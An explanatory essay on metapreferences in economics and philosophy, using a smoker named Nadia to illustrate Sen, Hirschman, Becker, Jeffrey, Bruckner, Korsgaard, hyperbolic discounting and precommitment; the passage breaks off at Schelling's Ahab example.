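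Whether phoning is best for Nadia depends on why she does it. *Rational Fools* contrasts two ways of departing from self-interest, sympathy and commitment. If the thought that her aunt is alone spoils Nadia's Sunday, she phones out of sympathy, and the call makes her better off too. The selfish ordering above is then wrong, because it leaves out her own distress. If she would enjoy the day just as much without phoning, but phones because she thinks she ought to, she acts from commitment, so one ordering can't represent both what is best for her and what she does.

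Sen had already used metarankings on a second problem, the prisoner's dilemma, in Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*|. Suppose Nadia and her flatmate Tomas each rank the ways of getting the kitchen clean like this:

the other cleans alone ≻ both clean ≻ nobody cleans ≻ I clean alone

Nadia and Tomas each do better by not cleaning, whatever the other does, so nobody cleans. That outcome is third on both lists. If both acted as though they preferred to clean regardless of what the other did, both would clean, which is second on both lists. Each would therefore be better off, by their real preferences, if both acted on a different ordering. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) quotes Sen's 1973 remark that people can behave "as if they are maximizing a different welfare function" from their own.

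This gives both of them a reason to want a joint change, but Nadia has no selfish reason to change alone. If Tomas doesn't change too, she will be cleaning by herself, which she ranks last.

A metaranking need not be a metapreference in the sense used here. Nadia can agree that the moral ordering of her Sundays is morally best without wanting to be someone who prefers visiting. Sen's idea covers her wish about cigarettes only when the metaranking expresses, as he put it elsewhere, what someone "would like his preference to be". Silva-Leander defines metapreferences more narrowly than Sen does, as rankings that the members of a group share once they take a bird's-eye view of their common interest. By that definition, Nadia's wish about cigarettes would not count, because it concerns only her.

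### What choices can show

Adding rankings makes it harder for economists, who mostly observe what people choose, to infer preferences from choices. In Samuelson's theory, if Nadia phones when she could have visited, we may infer at least that she doesn't prefer visiting. Silva-Leander examines what we can still infer if she has two rankings, one self-centered and one reasoned. He assumes that when the two directly conflict she picks both options, as she might when dividing up an afternoon. If she picks only one, neither ranking places the other option higher and at least one places her pick higher. An observer still can't tell whether she chose for comfort or on principle, and Silva-Leander gives the two explanations equal probability.

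Nadia can't both smoke and not smoke tonight, so she has to act on one ranking alone. We then learn even less from her choice, because the option she rejected may be far higher on the other ranking.

In *Against Parsimony* (1985; shorter version 1984), Hirschman looked for evidence of metapreferences in how people's choices change over time. He complained that economists tried to explain too much with a simple model of a self-interested, isolated individual who compares costs and benefits and then chooses. He proposed adding three complications to this model, the first of which was metapreferences.

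As Bianchi (2015) explains in *Disappointment and Public action*, Hirschman thought that metapreferences which always agree with a person's preferences have no independent existence, so an economist loses nothing by leaving them out. If they always conflict with her preferences, one may doubt that they exist at all. Suppose Nadia smokes every night for forty years and deplores it every night. Hirschman compares this to a tie-in purchase, where a shop will sell one article only together with another, except that here the customer insists on the second article, which is guilt about having preferred the cigarette. But if Nadia argues with herself for two years and then stops smoking, the metapreference helps to explain a change that her earlier preference doesn't.

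Frankfurt's unwilling addict is a hard case for this condition if he never manages to refrain. Frankfurt credits him with a second-order volition, but Hirschman would have grounds to doubt it. An economist who had only records of the addict's drug purchases couldn't distinguish him from an addict who doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

But Frankfurt says that the man tries everything, and such attempts usually show up in his other choices. He may pay for clinics, give his money to his sister to look after, or move to a town where he knows no dealers. None of this changes how much of the drug he takes, but these choices are hard to explain if he has no wish to be rid of the craving. We could also offer him the injection from Nadia's story. The unwilling addict would take it, whereas a man who merely feels guilty when he takes the drug would turn it down.

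So the condition is too strict if it requires the metapreference to change the choice it is about. It is more plausible if it requires only that the metapreference affect something the person does or would do. On this looser version, a metapreference that always agrees with a preference can also be real. A contented smoker who would refuse the injection has one, though her purchases never change. If the addict has tried nothing and would refuse a cure, Hirschman's doubt seems fair, although the addict could still count as wanting to stop in Frankfurt's broad sense of "want".

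A change in choice is also weak evidence of a metapreference by itself. Nadia might stop smoking because cigarettes become expensive or an illness ruins their taste, and a metapreference would play no part in either case. Economists could get better evidence by asking people, and *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* suggests collecting information on whether individuals identify with their preferences and with changes in them. But people may give flattering answers, which is one reason economists came to prefer studying choices.

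### Tastes, values and two kinds of change

Hirschman took the word "wanton" from Frankfurt but applied it to changes in preference rather than to agents. A wanton change is impulsive and unreflective, as when somebody sees an advertisement and switches from apples to pears. A reflective change comes after a person has formed a metapreference that conflicts with what she has been doing. The same person can undergo both kinds. Nadia may drift from tea to coffee in the same year that she argues herself out of smoking, though Frankfurt would not call her a wanton at any point in that year. Hirschman thought that economists had mainly studied wanton changes and that these were the less important kind.

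He added that a reflective change isn't really a change in tastes. A taste, he said, is almost by definition a preference people don't argue about, as in the Latin saying *de gustibus non est disputandum*, "there is no disputing about tastes". Once a person argues about it, with others or with herself, it becomes a value. Bianchi gives his conclusion as *de valoribus est disputandum*, "one should argue about values".

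Hirschman's definition works well for clear cases such as pears and the death penalty, but arguing is not a reliable sign of a value. Two friends can argue all evening about whether coriander tastes of soap, which is a matter of taste. Someone who has kept her promises all her life without thinking about it has a value that nobody has disputed. Watson's married man, who recoils from divorce without seeing any reason to, may argue with himself for months. By this definition, the arguing would turn his aversion into a value, even though he has found no reason for it. It would be safer to define a value as a preference for which a person thinks she could give reasons, and to treat arguing as a way she often finds out whether she has any.

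Bianchi thinks Hirschman's definition separates tastes from values too sharply. By treating tastes as beyond dispute, she argues, he made it hard to see how a person gets from an unexamined preference to a metapreference. In her view, people also revise their tastes through curiosity and surprise at how things turn out, so tastes are open to argument too. This seems right about Nadia, whose doubts might have begun one evening when she noticed that the cigarette didn't taste of much.

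### Discrimination as a taste and as a value

Hirschman was arguing against the Chicago economist Gary Becker. In a 1957 book, Becker had explained discriminatory hiring by a "taste for discrimination", which he measured by the money an employer would give up to indulge it. Suppose one applicant asks for $22 an hour, and another, who is equally good but belongs to a group the employer dislikes, asks for $20. If the employer acts as though hiring the second would cost him an extra $3 an hour, he compares $22 with $23 and hires the first. His prejudice costs him $2 an hour. If the government then charges him $2 for every hour worked by someone hired through such discrimination, he compares $24 with $23 and hires the second applicant, though he dislikes her group as much as before.

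In Hirschman's view, this treats a value like a taste for apples. An employer who discriminates can usually offer some defense of it, and other people can tell him why he is wrong. If they convince him, he will hire the second applicant even with no charge in place. Hirschman could accept that the charge would alter whom the employer hires this year, but according to Bianchi, he held that price changes alone can't bring about a reflective change in values.

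Twenty years after the book on discrimination, Becker took a more radical position with his colleague George Stigler. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes are stable and much the same in everybody. They take the Latin phrase to mean that we don't argue about tastes for the same reason we don't argue about the Rocky Mountains. On the usual reading, tastes differ and argument can't alter them, so an economist who traces some behavior to a taste has nothing further to explain. Stigler and Becker want the economist to keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes whenever two people behave differently or one person changes.

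This is less absurd than it sounds, because they use "price" in a wide sense. They treat a household as a small factory. It buys goods and combines them with time and skill to produce what its members really want, which Stigler and Becker call commodities. Each commodity has a "shadow price", which is what it costs the household to produce a little more of it. Their first example is music. The appreciation M that a person gets in year j depends on the time t she spends listening and on her musical skill S, and her skill depends on her earlier listening and on her education E:

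M_j = M(t_j, S_j), where S_j = h(M_{j−1}, M_{j−2}, …, E_j)

If past listening raises a person's skill at appreciating music, she gets more appreciation from an hour at a concert than she used to. The shadow price of appreciation falls, so she consumes more of it. On this account, she has become better at producing the appreciation she wanted and her tastes have not changed, even though she seems to have acquired a taste for music.

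Heroin has the opposite effect. Past use lowers the user's capacity for euphoria, so she needs more heroin for each unit of it, which raises its price. If her demand for euphoria is inelastic, meaning that she cuts back only a little when the price rises, she will use more heroin and get less euphoria. For Nadia, the commodity might be calm. Perhaps one cigarette used to give her ten minutes of it, and now two give her eight. Stigler and Becker infer that taxing a harmfully addictive good reduces addicts' use only a little and mainly takes their money. They also say that an addict who correctly foresaw the consequences is better off than if somebody had stopped her from using the drug, and that by "harmful" they don't mean unwise.

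Their model can represent part of Nadia's metapreference. She may wish that she could produce calm more efficiently, and the injection would then be a new technology, much as they suggest methadone might be for heroin. But the model cannot represent a wish to have different tastes, because it assumes that everyone has the same ones. If she would want to stop liking even a harmless cigarette, the model has to include independence as another commodity.

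Becker's 1957 and 1977 positions are hard to reconcile. If tastes are much the same in everybody, as he argued in 1977, a taste for discrimination can't explain why one employer discriminates and his neighbor doesn't, so the 1957 explanation is incomplete.

The two positions also lead to different expectations about the employer. If he has a fixed taste for discrimination, the charge changes his hiring only while it lasts, and arguing with him achieves nothing. On the later view, the charge could have a lasting effect, because he may learn to get on with people he used to avoid by working beside them, and he would keep that skill after the charge ended. Argument could also work if it gave him new information. Stigler and Becker say that advertising works this way. An advertisement gives a consumer knowledge, "real or fancied", about what a product will do for her, which changes the price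 of what she wants rather than her wants. Similarly, showing the employer that the second applicant is as good as the first corrects his estimate of a cost.

To decide between Hirschman and the later Becker, one would need an employer who already knows that the applicants are equally good, faces no new charge and has no new experience of working with the group, but stops discriminating because somebody persuades him that it is unjust. Hirschman can easily explain this. Stigler and Becker would have to find a hidden price, perhaps the discomfort the employer now feels when he discriminates. They admit that their hypothesis is a claim about the world that nobody can prove directly, and they ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. That is fair, but if an economist may count any change of conscience as a change of price, it is hard to say what behavior the hypothesis excludes.

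### Whether simple models can represent values

Many economists would answer that Hirschman underestimated their tools. Cserne (2019), in *The Uneasy Case for Parsimony in (Law and) Economics*, agrees that economists can model values and says they have done so for years. In some models people get utility from following a norm, while in others they follow it because they benefit from a reputation for honesty. Robert Cooter has modeled morality as a technique of self-control, and Cserne shows how one could interpret such a model by dividing a person into a higher self that calculates and a lower self that follows the rules the higher self has chosen. This interpretation fits even metapreferences into a model of rational choice.

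The philosopher Jon Elster had objected that at least one version of this idea makes no sense. He said nobody can choose to care more about the future, because anyone who wants to be moved by long-term concerns is already moved by them. This seems too hasty, since Nadia may want to care more about being sixty and still care very little at half past eight. Cserne thinks economists can answer the objection by giving up the idea of a single agent with a single set of preferences, which concedes a good deal to Hirschman.

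Cserne offers three arguments for keeping models simple anyway. First, experienced professional traders with a lot at stake behave roughly as the simple model predicts. Second, it is convenient to start by assuming self-interest and rationality, then relax those assumptions where they fail. Third, people who design institutions are wise not to rely on everybody being virtuous. These are good reasons to leave metapreferences out of many models, but not reasons to think that people don't have them.

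A model that records a value as a taste leaves out whether the value is justified, even if the model's predictions are correct. Cserne quotes the legal scholar Eyal Zamir, who points out that individuals have the final say about what they prefer, but their judgments may be sound or unsound. Whether a judgment is right depends on its justification, not on how many people hold it or how strongly. A cost-benefit analysis that adds up what people would pay ignores this difference. Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein want government agencies to include moral commitments in such sums, so that protecting dolphins counts for more if many people would pay to protect them. By the same method, the employer's dislike of a group should count too. Posner and Sunstein exclude racist preferences because including them would be illegal. Cserne observes that they don't ask whether there are also moral reasons to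 exclude them.

On Zamir's distinction, if Nadia's two wishes are both preferences, it would be odd to call either one mistaken. But if her wish not to like cigarettes expresses a judgment, it could be a bad one, and someone might talk her out of it.

### Where reflective changes come from

In *Shifting Involvements* (1982), Hirschman had argued that disappointment starts such conflicts. As Bianchi describes his account, people buy things or join causes expecting satisfaction, and often get less than they expected. Durable goods are especially likely to disappoint. A meal is gone once eaten and the next can be just as good, but a refrigerator gives pleasure for only a week or so before its owner takes it for granted. People who have filled their homes with such things may begin to wonder whether this is what they want to want, and some of them turn to politics. Politics then disappoints them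 too, and they return to private life.

Hirschman was explaining why people change, and he didn't claim that a metapreference should prevail over the preference it opposes. If anything, his account of disappointment makes that claim harder to defend. The shopper who becomes an activist has a metapreference against shopping, and ten years later the same person, tired of meetings, has one against activism. If a metapreference were right just for being a metapreference, she would be right both times. McPherson (1984) reports that Hirschman thought such people superior to the textbook rational actor because they can imagine more than one kind of happiness and leave one to look for another. He admired their ability to change, whichever direction they took. Nadia might give up smoking after two years of argument, find her evenings dull without it, and come to wish she were less strict about her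 pleasures. If she started smoking again for that reason, the second change would be as reflective as the first.

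## How much a metapreference should count in a rational choice

Hirschman left open whether a person ought to act on a metapreference, and decision theorists have taken up that question. They have also asked whether a rational person can disagree with her own preferences, because if she can't, there is no such conflict to weigh.

### Preferring one preference to another

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote about the subject in 1974, in *Preferences among Preferences*. In his version of decision theory, people rank propositions and not only actions. The desirability of a proposition A is the utility that a person expects if A is true:

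des A = E(u | A)

A person prefers A to B if A is more desirable to her than B (des A > des B). She can therefore have preferences about things she can't affect, such as tomorrow's weather. Nadia can likewise prefer not to like cigarettes, even if she can't change whether she likes them.

Moutafakis (1987), in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences*, explains that Jeffrey wrote preferences with a connective, Pref, which has the same grammar as a symbol for "implies". It joins two sentences to make a longer one. Let S be the sentence "Nadia smokes tonight" and N the sentence "Nadia doesn't smoke tonight". Then "S Pref N" is also a sentence, which is true on the balcony, and it can stand on either side of another Pref. Nadia's conflict looks like this:

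S Pref N

(N Pref S) Pref (S Pref N)

The two lines are consistent, because the second means only that Nadia would like "N Pref S" to be true. Logicians have since built systems for such sentences. Jiang and Naumov (2024), in *A logic of higher-order preferences*, propose one that is sound and complete, meaning that it proves all and only its valid formulas, and decidable, meaning that a mechanical procedure can tell which formulas those are. They define a second-order preference as preferring agents who have a certain kind of preference to other agents, so Nadia would be comparing two versions of herself. A logic like this can show that her wish makes sense, but not that it is reasonable.

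Some philosophers argue that anyone who wants to have a desire for its own sake must already have it. If they are right, Nadia already has some desire to abstain. She can still have a stronger desire to smoke, so her conflict remains.

### Whether a rational person must prefer her own preferences

In 2018, Alejandro Pérez Carballo argued that Jeffrey's notation can't represent someone like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. He says plausible assumptions imply that a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If he is right, the two lines above can't describe anyone who is even minimally rational.

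One way to reach this conclusion is to think of preferences as tools for making choices. It takes four assumptions:

1. Nadia prefers smoking to abstaining only if she values smoking more, so v(S) > v(N).
2. She acts on whichever preference she has.
3. A preference matters to her only because of the action it leads to.
4. If she is minimally rational, she ranks preferences by what matters to her about them, judged by her present values.

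Nadia prefers smoking, so v(S) > v(N). If she keeps this preference, she will smoke, so the preference is worth v(S) to her. If she had the opposite preference, she would abstain, and that preference would be worth only v(N). Judged by her present values, then, her present preference is the better one to have. So she must prefer it:

(S Pref N) Pref (N Pref S)

This is the reverse of her metapreference. The reasoning also works when she has more than two options, because her own preferences always pick something she values at least as much as anything other preferences would pick. If she had to send someone to shop for her, nobody would choose better by her standards than a person with exactly her tastes.

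A defender of Jeffrey could deny that people always act on their preferences. Frankfurt's physician, for example, can want to crave a drug once he has made sure that the craving won't lead him to take it. But this reply doesn't apply to Nadia, because she does act on her preference.

Nadia needs to deny that a preference matters only because of the action it leads to, and she has good reasons to do so. A shopkeeper who would rather fight a robber than hand over the till may never have to fight, because robbers know this about him and go elsewhere. His preference is useful even though he never acts on it. A preference can also be unpleasant to have, or matter to someone for its own sake, as when Nadia wants to stop liking cigarettes out of loyalty to her brother. Jeffrey's theory allows for this, since it lets people care about any proposition, including propositions about what they want.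 So the argument gives Nadia a good test. If she objects to her liking for cigarettes, she has to be able to point to something she minds about it other than the smoking it leads to.

### Four views of how much it counts

Even if Nadia can, we still need to know what she should do about the cigarette. This is a question about instrumental rationality, which is about taking suitable means to one's ends, whether or not those ends are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* mentions that some people regard decision theory as a theory of instrumental rationality.

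On the trumping view, a metapreference always overrides a first-order preference that conflicts with it. In 1992 the philosopher Alfred Mele considered a decision theory "that has higher-order preferences prescriptively trumping competing lower-order ones". Such a theory would give Nadia a simple rule, which is to act as she would if she had the preferences she wants to have.

In 2011 Donald Bruckner used the case of Kara to argue against the trumping view. Kara prefers saving her money to spending it now, but she would prefer to prefer spending. We can imagine that she envies her carefree friends. The trumping view implies that she should go out and spend, which seems wrong when she would rather have the savings and spending wouldn't make her carefree.

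Mele has a case that raises a similar problem for the trumping view. As Ji recounts it, a young man called Bruce agrees to take part in a crime, but loses his nerve and leaves before it starts. If Bruce wishes that his fear had not moved him, the trumping view implies that he should have stayed. Even if the view is about instrumental rationality and not morality, a purely selfish Bruce might be better off at home, and a wish to be braver doesn't seem enough to settle whether he should have stayed.

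A defender of trumping might say that Kara's wish isn't what she prefers all things considered, an objection Bruckner says Luc Bovens suggested to him. Bruckner agrees that the wish carries little force, but he prefers to distinguish a mere second-order preference from a fully reflective judgment about a first-order preference. Kara may wish that she preferred spending and still judge, on reflection, that saving is the better preference to have. A. C. W. Bethel gives an example in which the wish and the judgment conflict. Someone wants a Porsche and also wants to stop wanting things like Porsches, but he concludes that he ought to get rid of the desire to stop, because it is spoiling his fun. If reflective judgments have authority, they have it because they are judgments, which is close to Watson's point against Frankfurt.

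Even someone who accepts trumping needs to know how to change the rest of a person's preferences to fit. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (2021) offers a method. It borrows from a theory of how to revise beliefs when new information contradicts them, which gets its name from the initials of its three inventors. Suppose Nadia prefers smoking to chewing gum, and chewing gum to having nothing:

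smoke ≻ gum ≻ nothing

Her metapreference requires her to rank nothing above smoking. If she simply adds this, she gets a circle, so she must also give up either her preference for smoking over gum or her preference for gum over nothing. The proposal is that she decide by ranking the comparisons themselves, much as Sen ranked whole orderings. If she cares more about keeping gum above nothing, she ends up with

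gum ≻ nothing ≻ smoke

This is a useful procedure, but it starts after she has decided that the new preference takes priority. In belief revision theory, too, a person normally accepts the new information and then asks which old beliefs to drop. Showing that trumping can be carried out neatly doesn't justify it.

A more modest view is that a metapreference adds weight to the first-order preference it favors. Kara's wish would give her some reason to spend, but she could still have more reason to save. This avoids the worst results of trumping, but her wish would still make spending the better choice when the two options are otherwise almost equally good. Bruckner rejects this view too. He thinks a second-order preference is relevant only to actions that help change or maintain a first-order preference, not to actions aimed at ordinary ends. If Kara buys a coat, she gets the coat but may still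 prefer saving as much as before.

Someone who gives weight to a metapreference may also count the same reason twice. If Nadia wants to stop liking cigarettes because they damage her lungs, she should already have counted that damage when she compared smoking with abstaining, so she shouldn't add anything for the metapreference. She might instead have another reason, such as loyalty to her brother. If leaving the packet in the drawer tonight is a way of being loyal, that is a reason to leave it there, and the metapreference again adds nothing.

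In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard asks instead when a preference gives a reason at all. People are self-conscious, so when they notice an impulse they can step back and ask whether to act on it. According to Korsgaard, a preference gives a person a reason only if she endorses it on reflection. If Nadia doesn't endorse her preference for smoking, it gives her no reason to smoke that her other reasons would need to outweigh. Bruckner assumes the opposite, that preferring X to Y is a reason to pursue X, though he acknowledges that some philosophers dispute this.

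The view's answer about Kara depends on what endorsing means. If it means wanting to have the preference, then Kara doesn't endorse her preference for saving and has no reason to save, which is nearly as hard to believe as the claim that she should spend. She would have no reason to spend either, because she doesn't yet prefer spending and the condition can only take a reason away. If endorsing means judging that the preference is a good one to act on, Kara probably does endorse saving, and the view gives a sensible answer about her. Bruckner himself used a test of endorsement in earlier work on people who, like the fox with the sour grapes, come to prefer what they can get. He counted such a preference as rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, whether or not she ever reflects on it. So he objects to treating any second-order preference as though it came from reflection, not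 to reflection itself.

Bruckner thinks people should integrate their second-order preferences into the same ordering as everything else they want. To do this, Nadia has to rank larger possibilities, each of which includes both what she does and what she wants. If she just added the preference she wants to have to her existing ones, she would rank smoking both above and below abstaining. Bruckner sets out these larger possibilities in a diagram taken from Jeffrey. A metapreference then counts for as much as it changes the ranking, which may be a lot or very little.

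### An evening in numbers

To compare these views, suppose Nadia assigns the following illustrative values to the four ways her evening could go.

| | Nadia smokes | Nadia abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **She has the craving** | 6 | 4 |
| **She has no craving** | 1 | 10 |

She prefers smoking by 6 to 4 when she has the craving, but would prefer abstaining by 10 to 1 without it. If she acts on whichever preference she has, having the craving is worth 6 to her and being free of it is worth 10. So she prefers not to prefer smoking, and both of Jeffrey's lines are true of her.

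Tonight she has the craving, and she can't remove it before bedtime. On the integration view she should smoke, because the only values open to her are 6 for smoking and 4 for abstaining. The value of 10 is out of reach, and abstaining doesn't bring her any closer to it. On the trumping view she should abstain, because that is what she would do with the preferences she wants to have, even though she values abstaining 2 less than smoking. If a metapreference adds weight, she should abstain only if it adds more than 2 to the value of abstaining.

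On Korsgaard's view, it matters what the 6 consists of. If part of it is just the satisfaction of a desire that Nadia doesn't endorse, that part should not count, and abstaining might be the better choice. But part of it may be relief. Nadia can reject the craving and still endorse wanting to sit comfortably for ten minutes, just as someone who hates having hay fever has a reason to take a tablet. A defender of trumping could also object that the 6 is too high. But if the numbers already include everything Nadia cares about, including how she feels about giving in, it is hard to see what she has left out.

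The integration view gives the metapreference more to do when Nadia can change what she wants. Suppose that before dinner somebody offers her a treatment that removes the craving at once. If she takes it, she will abstain and get 10, less the cost c. If she doesn't, she will smoke and get 6. She should take it if

10 − c > 6

that is, if it costs her less than 4. If the treatment works only half the time, she should pay anything less than 2. If she were going to abstain whatever happened, as the trumping view recommends, it would be worth up to 6 to her, because the alternative would be an evening of unsatisfied craving worth only 4.

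Abstaining may itself be a treatment. Suppose there is some chance q that one night without a cigarette would free Nadia from the craving for the next thirty evenings, and that otherwise she would go on smoking. She gives up 2 tonight for a chance of gaining 4 on each of thirty evenings, so she should abstain if

30 × 4q > 2

This is true if q is more than one in sixty. The integration view therefore permits less indulgence than it first seems to. Similarly, someone who likes being fond of running may have a reason to run in the rain, to maintain that fondness. In both cases, the person has this reason only because the action affects their later preferences.

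It also matters that Nadia knows she has the craving. Jeffrey's desirability is the value she expects given that something is true, so it includes what her action would tell her about herself. Suppose she isn't sure whether what she feels is the craving or only restlessness, and that abstaining would be a sign that it was restlessness. If p is the probability that she has the craving, given that she abstains, then

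des N = 4p + 10(1 − p)

This is more than 6 whenever p is below two thirds. So if smoking would confirm the craving and is worth 6, Jeffrey's formula favors abstaining, even though abstaining would only be evidence against the craving and wouldn't remove it. Many decision theorists consider this a fault in the formula and would tell Nadia to consider only what her action causes. On the balcony she can feel the craving, so p is 1 and the problem doesn't arise.

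### What the numbers assume about desires

Pérez Carballo's conclusion doesn't apply to the table because the same action has different values there depending on what Nadia wants. Abstaining is worth 10 without the craving and 4 with it. If desires mattered only because of the actions they led to, smoking would be worth 6 and abstaining 4, with or without the craving. Losing the craving would then lead Nadia to abstain and get 4 instead of 6, so she would have no reason to want to lose it. The table therefore assumes that desires also matter apart from the actions they lead to. It doesn't show whether this is because an unsatisfied craving is miserable, because cigarettes are dull without one, or because Nadia minds being a person who has it.

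Someone who agrees with Pérez Carballo could accept all the numbers and deny that Nadia's preferences conflict. On this view, her real preferences are the whole table, and the craving is one of her circumstances, like a headache. A person with a headache prefers taking an aspirin to not taking one and would also prefer to have no headache, but that doesn't mean she disapproves of her preference for aspirin. Nadia doesn't disapprove of her table either, since she would keep it after the treatment and uses it to judge that the treatment is worth having.

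This seems a fair description of a smoker who thinks of her craving as something that happens to her. It fits less well if she thinks of smoking as one of her pleasures, because then her liking for it is part of what she values and not just a circumstance in which she has to choose. It also fits badly when somebody wants a different table, such as a man who cares little about strangers but wishes he cared more. No craving keeps him from acting on his values. If he wants to care more only so that he will give more to charity, the argument from preferences as tools applies to him, because by his present values the extra giving isn't worth it. If he thinks that caring about people is a good way to be, the argument leaves out his reason for wanting to change.

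### What choices could reveal

An observer who sees Nadia smoke can't recover her table, because she smokes in only one of its four squares. Ji tries to infer more by looking at what people could have chosen as well as what they chose. He represents an act of choosing as a pair (x, A), in which A is the menu of options and x is the one chosen, and he shows that under certain axioms its value is

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A))

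Here v measures how good each option is according to the preferences the person thinks she ideally should have, and r(A) is her reference, the option on the menu that she compares her choice with. Suppose v is 5 for abstaining and 2 for smoking. If Nadia's reference is smoking, perhaps because that is what she expects of herself, then abstaining is worth 3, which Ji would interpret as pride. If her reference is abstaining, then abstaining is worth 0 and smoking is worth −3, which he would interpret as guilt.

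His key axiom, Relativity, is that any two menus each contain an option such that choosing one is exactly as good as choosing the other. The idea is that people can choose well from a bad menu and badly from a good one. It follows that all choices from single-option menus are equally good, since the person gives nothing up. For example, Nadia deserves no credit for abstaining if there are no cigarettes in the flat.

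People also care about what they get, so Ji adds a term for the outcome:

U(x, A) = u(x) + v(x) − v(r(A))

Suppose that, as an outcome, Nadia values smoking 5 more than abstaining, but her ideal ranking favors abstaining by 3. The reference is the same whichever option she picks, so it doesn't affect her choice, and she smokes by a margin of 2. She would also smoke by a margin of 2 if she valued smoking only 2 more than abstaining and had no ideal about it. As long as the menu stays the same, the observer can't tell the two cases apart.

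An observer can learn more when the menu changes. Ji imagines a man who divides money between himself and a stranger. He can split it fairly, 5 each, or keep 6 and leave the stranger 4. He expects himself to be selfish but thinks he should be generous, so he takes pride in choosing the fair split. If a third option gives them 7 each, he gives up nothing by choosing it, so he can't be proud of it. If he cares enough about pride, he may remove that option beforehand and then choose 5 each. This would be good evidence that he valued something about the act of choosing, since the option he removed was better for both of them and wasn't a temptation he needed to avoid.

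Keeping the better option, though, doesn't show that the dictator cares only about money. Striking it off is also a choice, and he may feel bad about having made both of them poorer. Ji also suggests combining choices with people's own reports of pride and guilt. Another suggestion is to let the stranger pick a dictator after seeing how several candidates chose in earlier games. The stranger would presumably pick someone who had chosen 5 each over 6 and 4, and avoid someone who had done the opposite. A candidate who had no choice, or who had chosen 7 each, would rank in between, because neither has revealed anything about fairness. This tests the axioms directly, but the stranger is ranking other people's preferences, and only for the sake of his own money, so the test can't show whether anyone has preferences about their own preferences.

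Ji (2026), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices*, revises the theory to identify separately what an evaluator thinks of an outcome and what she thinks of the preference that a choice reveals. If Nadia is her own evaluator and her choices from different menus fit the axioms, an observer could learn how much she minds choosing to smoke, but not how much she minds wanting to, since longing doesn't show in what she picks. Offering her the treatment at different prices would be more useful for that. He still wouldn't know whether she was paying to be rid of the desire or of the smoking, and to find out he would have to repeat the offer with harmless cigarettes.

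## When an earlier decision conflicts with a later desire

Nadia often decides at breakfast not to smoke that evening, but by half past eight she prefers to smoke. She has learned nothing new about tobacco since breakfast. The only change is that the cigarette is closer in time, which can be enough to reverse a preference.

People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Standard economic theory assumes that a reward loses the same proportion of its remaining value with every extra day of waiting, so its value falls along an exponential curve. According to Ainslie (2003), in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego*, experiments on animals and people have repeatedly fitted a hyperbolic curve better. The usual formula for it is

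V = A / (1 + kD)

Here A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, k measures how steeply the person discounts, and V is what the reward is worth to her now.

Suppose k is 1 per day, which is very steep but makes the arithmetic easy, and someone can have 50 now or 100 in three days. The 50 is worth 50 to her now, and the 100 is worth 100/4, or 25, so she takes the 50. Ten days earlier, the smaller reward was worth 50/11, or about 4.5, and the larger was worth 100/14, or about 7.1, so she preferred to wait. The two values are equal when the smaller reward is two days away, and after that she prefers the smaller reward.

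Exponential discounting can't produce this reversal. If a reward keeps a fixed fraction d of its value each day, the person compares 50 with 100 × d³ however far away both rewards are. An impatient person with a d of 0.7 compares 50 with about 34, so she prefers the smaller reward whether it is available today or in ten days.

Other theorists attribute the switch to a surge of appetite triggered by a cue, such as the smell of a neighbor's cigarette. Ainslie, a psychiatrist, replies that cues precede almost every reward, so people should learn to expect the surge and plan for it. But a person can expect a craving and still see little value in satisfying it, as Nadia might at breakfast. Preferences can therefore reverse with time even if Ainslie is wrong about the curve.

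### Why a reversal is not yet a metapreference

The hyperbolic discounting formula assigns values to rewards but does not represent what a person thinks of her own preferences. Animals also discount hyperbolically, presumably without evaluating their own desires.

In his Tanner lectures at the University of Michigan, *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) points out that people normally want their later preferences to govern their later choices. A traveler who knows she will want to watch a film tonight books a room with a television. Another traveler expects the same desire but asks for a room without a television, because she already wants to stop herself from acting on it.

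Even the second traveler may not have a metapreference, because she may only want to get some sleep. We could ask whether she would rather have the hotel remove the television or her wish to watch it, if both were equally easy and lasted only for the night. If she doesn't care which, she objects to staying up late, not to her wish to watch television. Nadia does have a metapreference as well as a plan, because she would rather lose her liking for cigarettes than have somebody lock up the packet.

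Ulysses is the standard example of precommitment, which means acting now to restrict or penalize one's later choices. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax and tie him to the mast. He orders them to tie him tighter if he begs for release. He could have used the wax himself, but he wants to feel the longing and be unable to act on it. He therefore binds himself without having a metapreference against his desire.

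Most people use simpler methods. Schelling's examples include putting the alarm clock across the room and not keeping cigarettes in the house. Nadia could also adopt a rule. Suppose that every day she faces the choice between 50 now and 100 three days later. If she decides one day at a time, she always takes the 50. If she decides once for today and the next fourteen days, the formula gives the fifteen smaller rewards a total value of about 165.9 and the fifteen larger ones about 166.2, so she narrowly prefers to wait. Ainslie thinks grouping choices in this way explains much of what people call willpower. With exponential discounting, grouping them would make no difference.

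But Nadia can still break the rule tonight and resume it tomorrow. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, try to explain why she might not. In their model, people don't accurately remember how tempted they were in the past, so they judge their willpower by what they did. If Nadia smokes tonight, she will have less reason to believe she can refrain tomorrow, and her fear of this can outweigh her desire for the cigarette.

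The same model implies that rules can do harm. A person afraid of looking weak to herself may treat every small indulgence as a test, and Bénabou and Tirole connect this with miserliness, overwork and anorexia. They also cite an experiment in which about a quarter of the subjects chose a prize such as a massage or a gourmet meal over cash of equal or greater value, explaining that they would have spent the cash on something like the rent. These subjects were committing themselves to pleasure, so we can't assume that the earlier self is always the austere one. The economist Tyler Cowen has defended the impulsive self against rules that restrain it.

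### Which self a helper or a court should obey

Schelling begins his lectures with a scene from an old film of *Moby Dick*. Captain Ahab has lost a leg to the whale, and the ship's blacksmith is coming to cauterize the stump with a hot iron. Ahab understands what will happen and why. He begs the men not to do it, and three of them hold him down.

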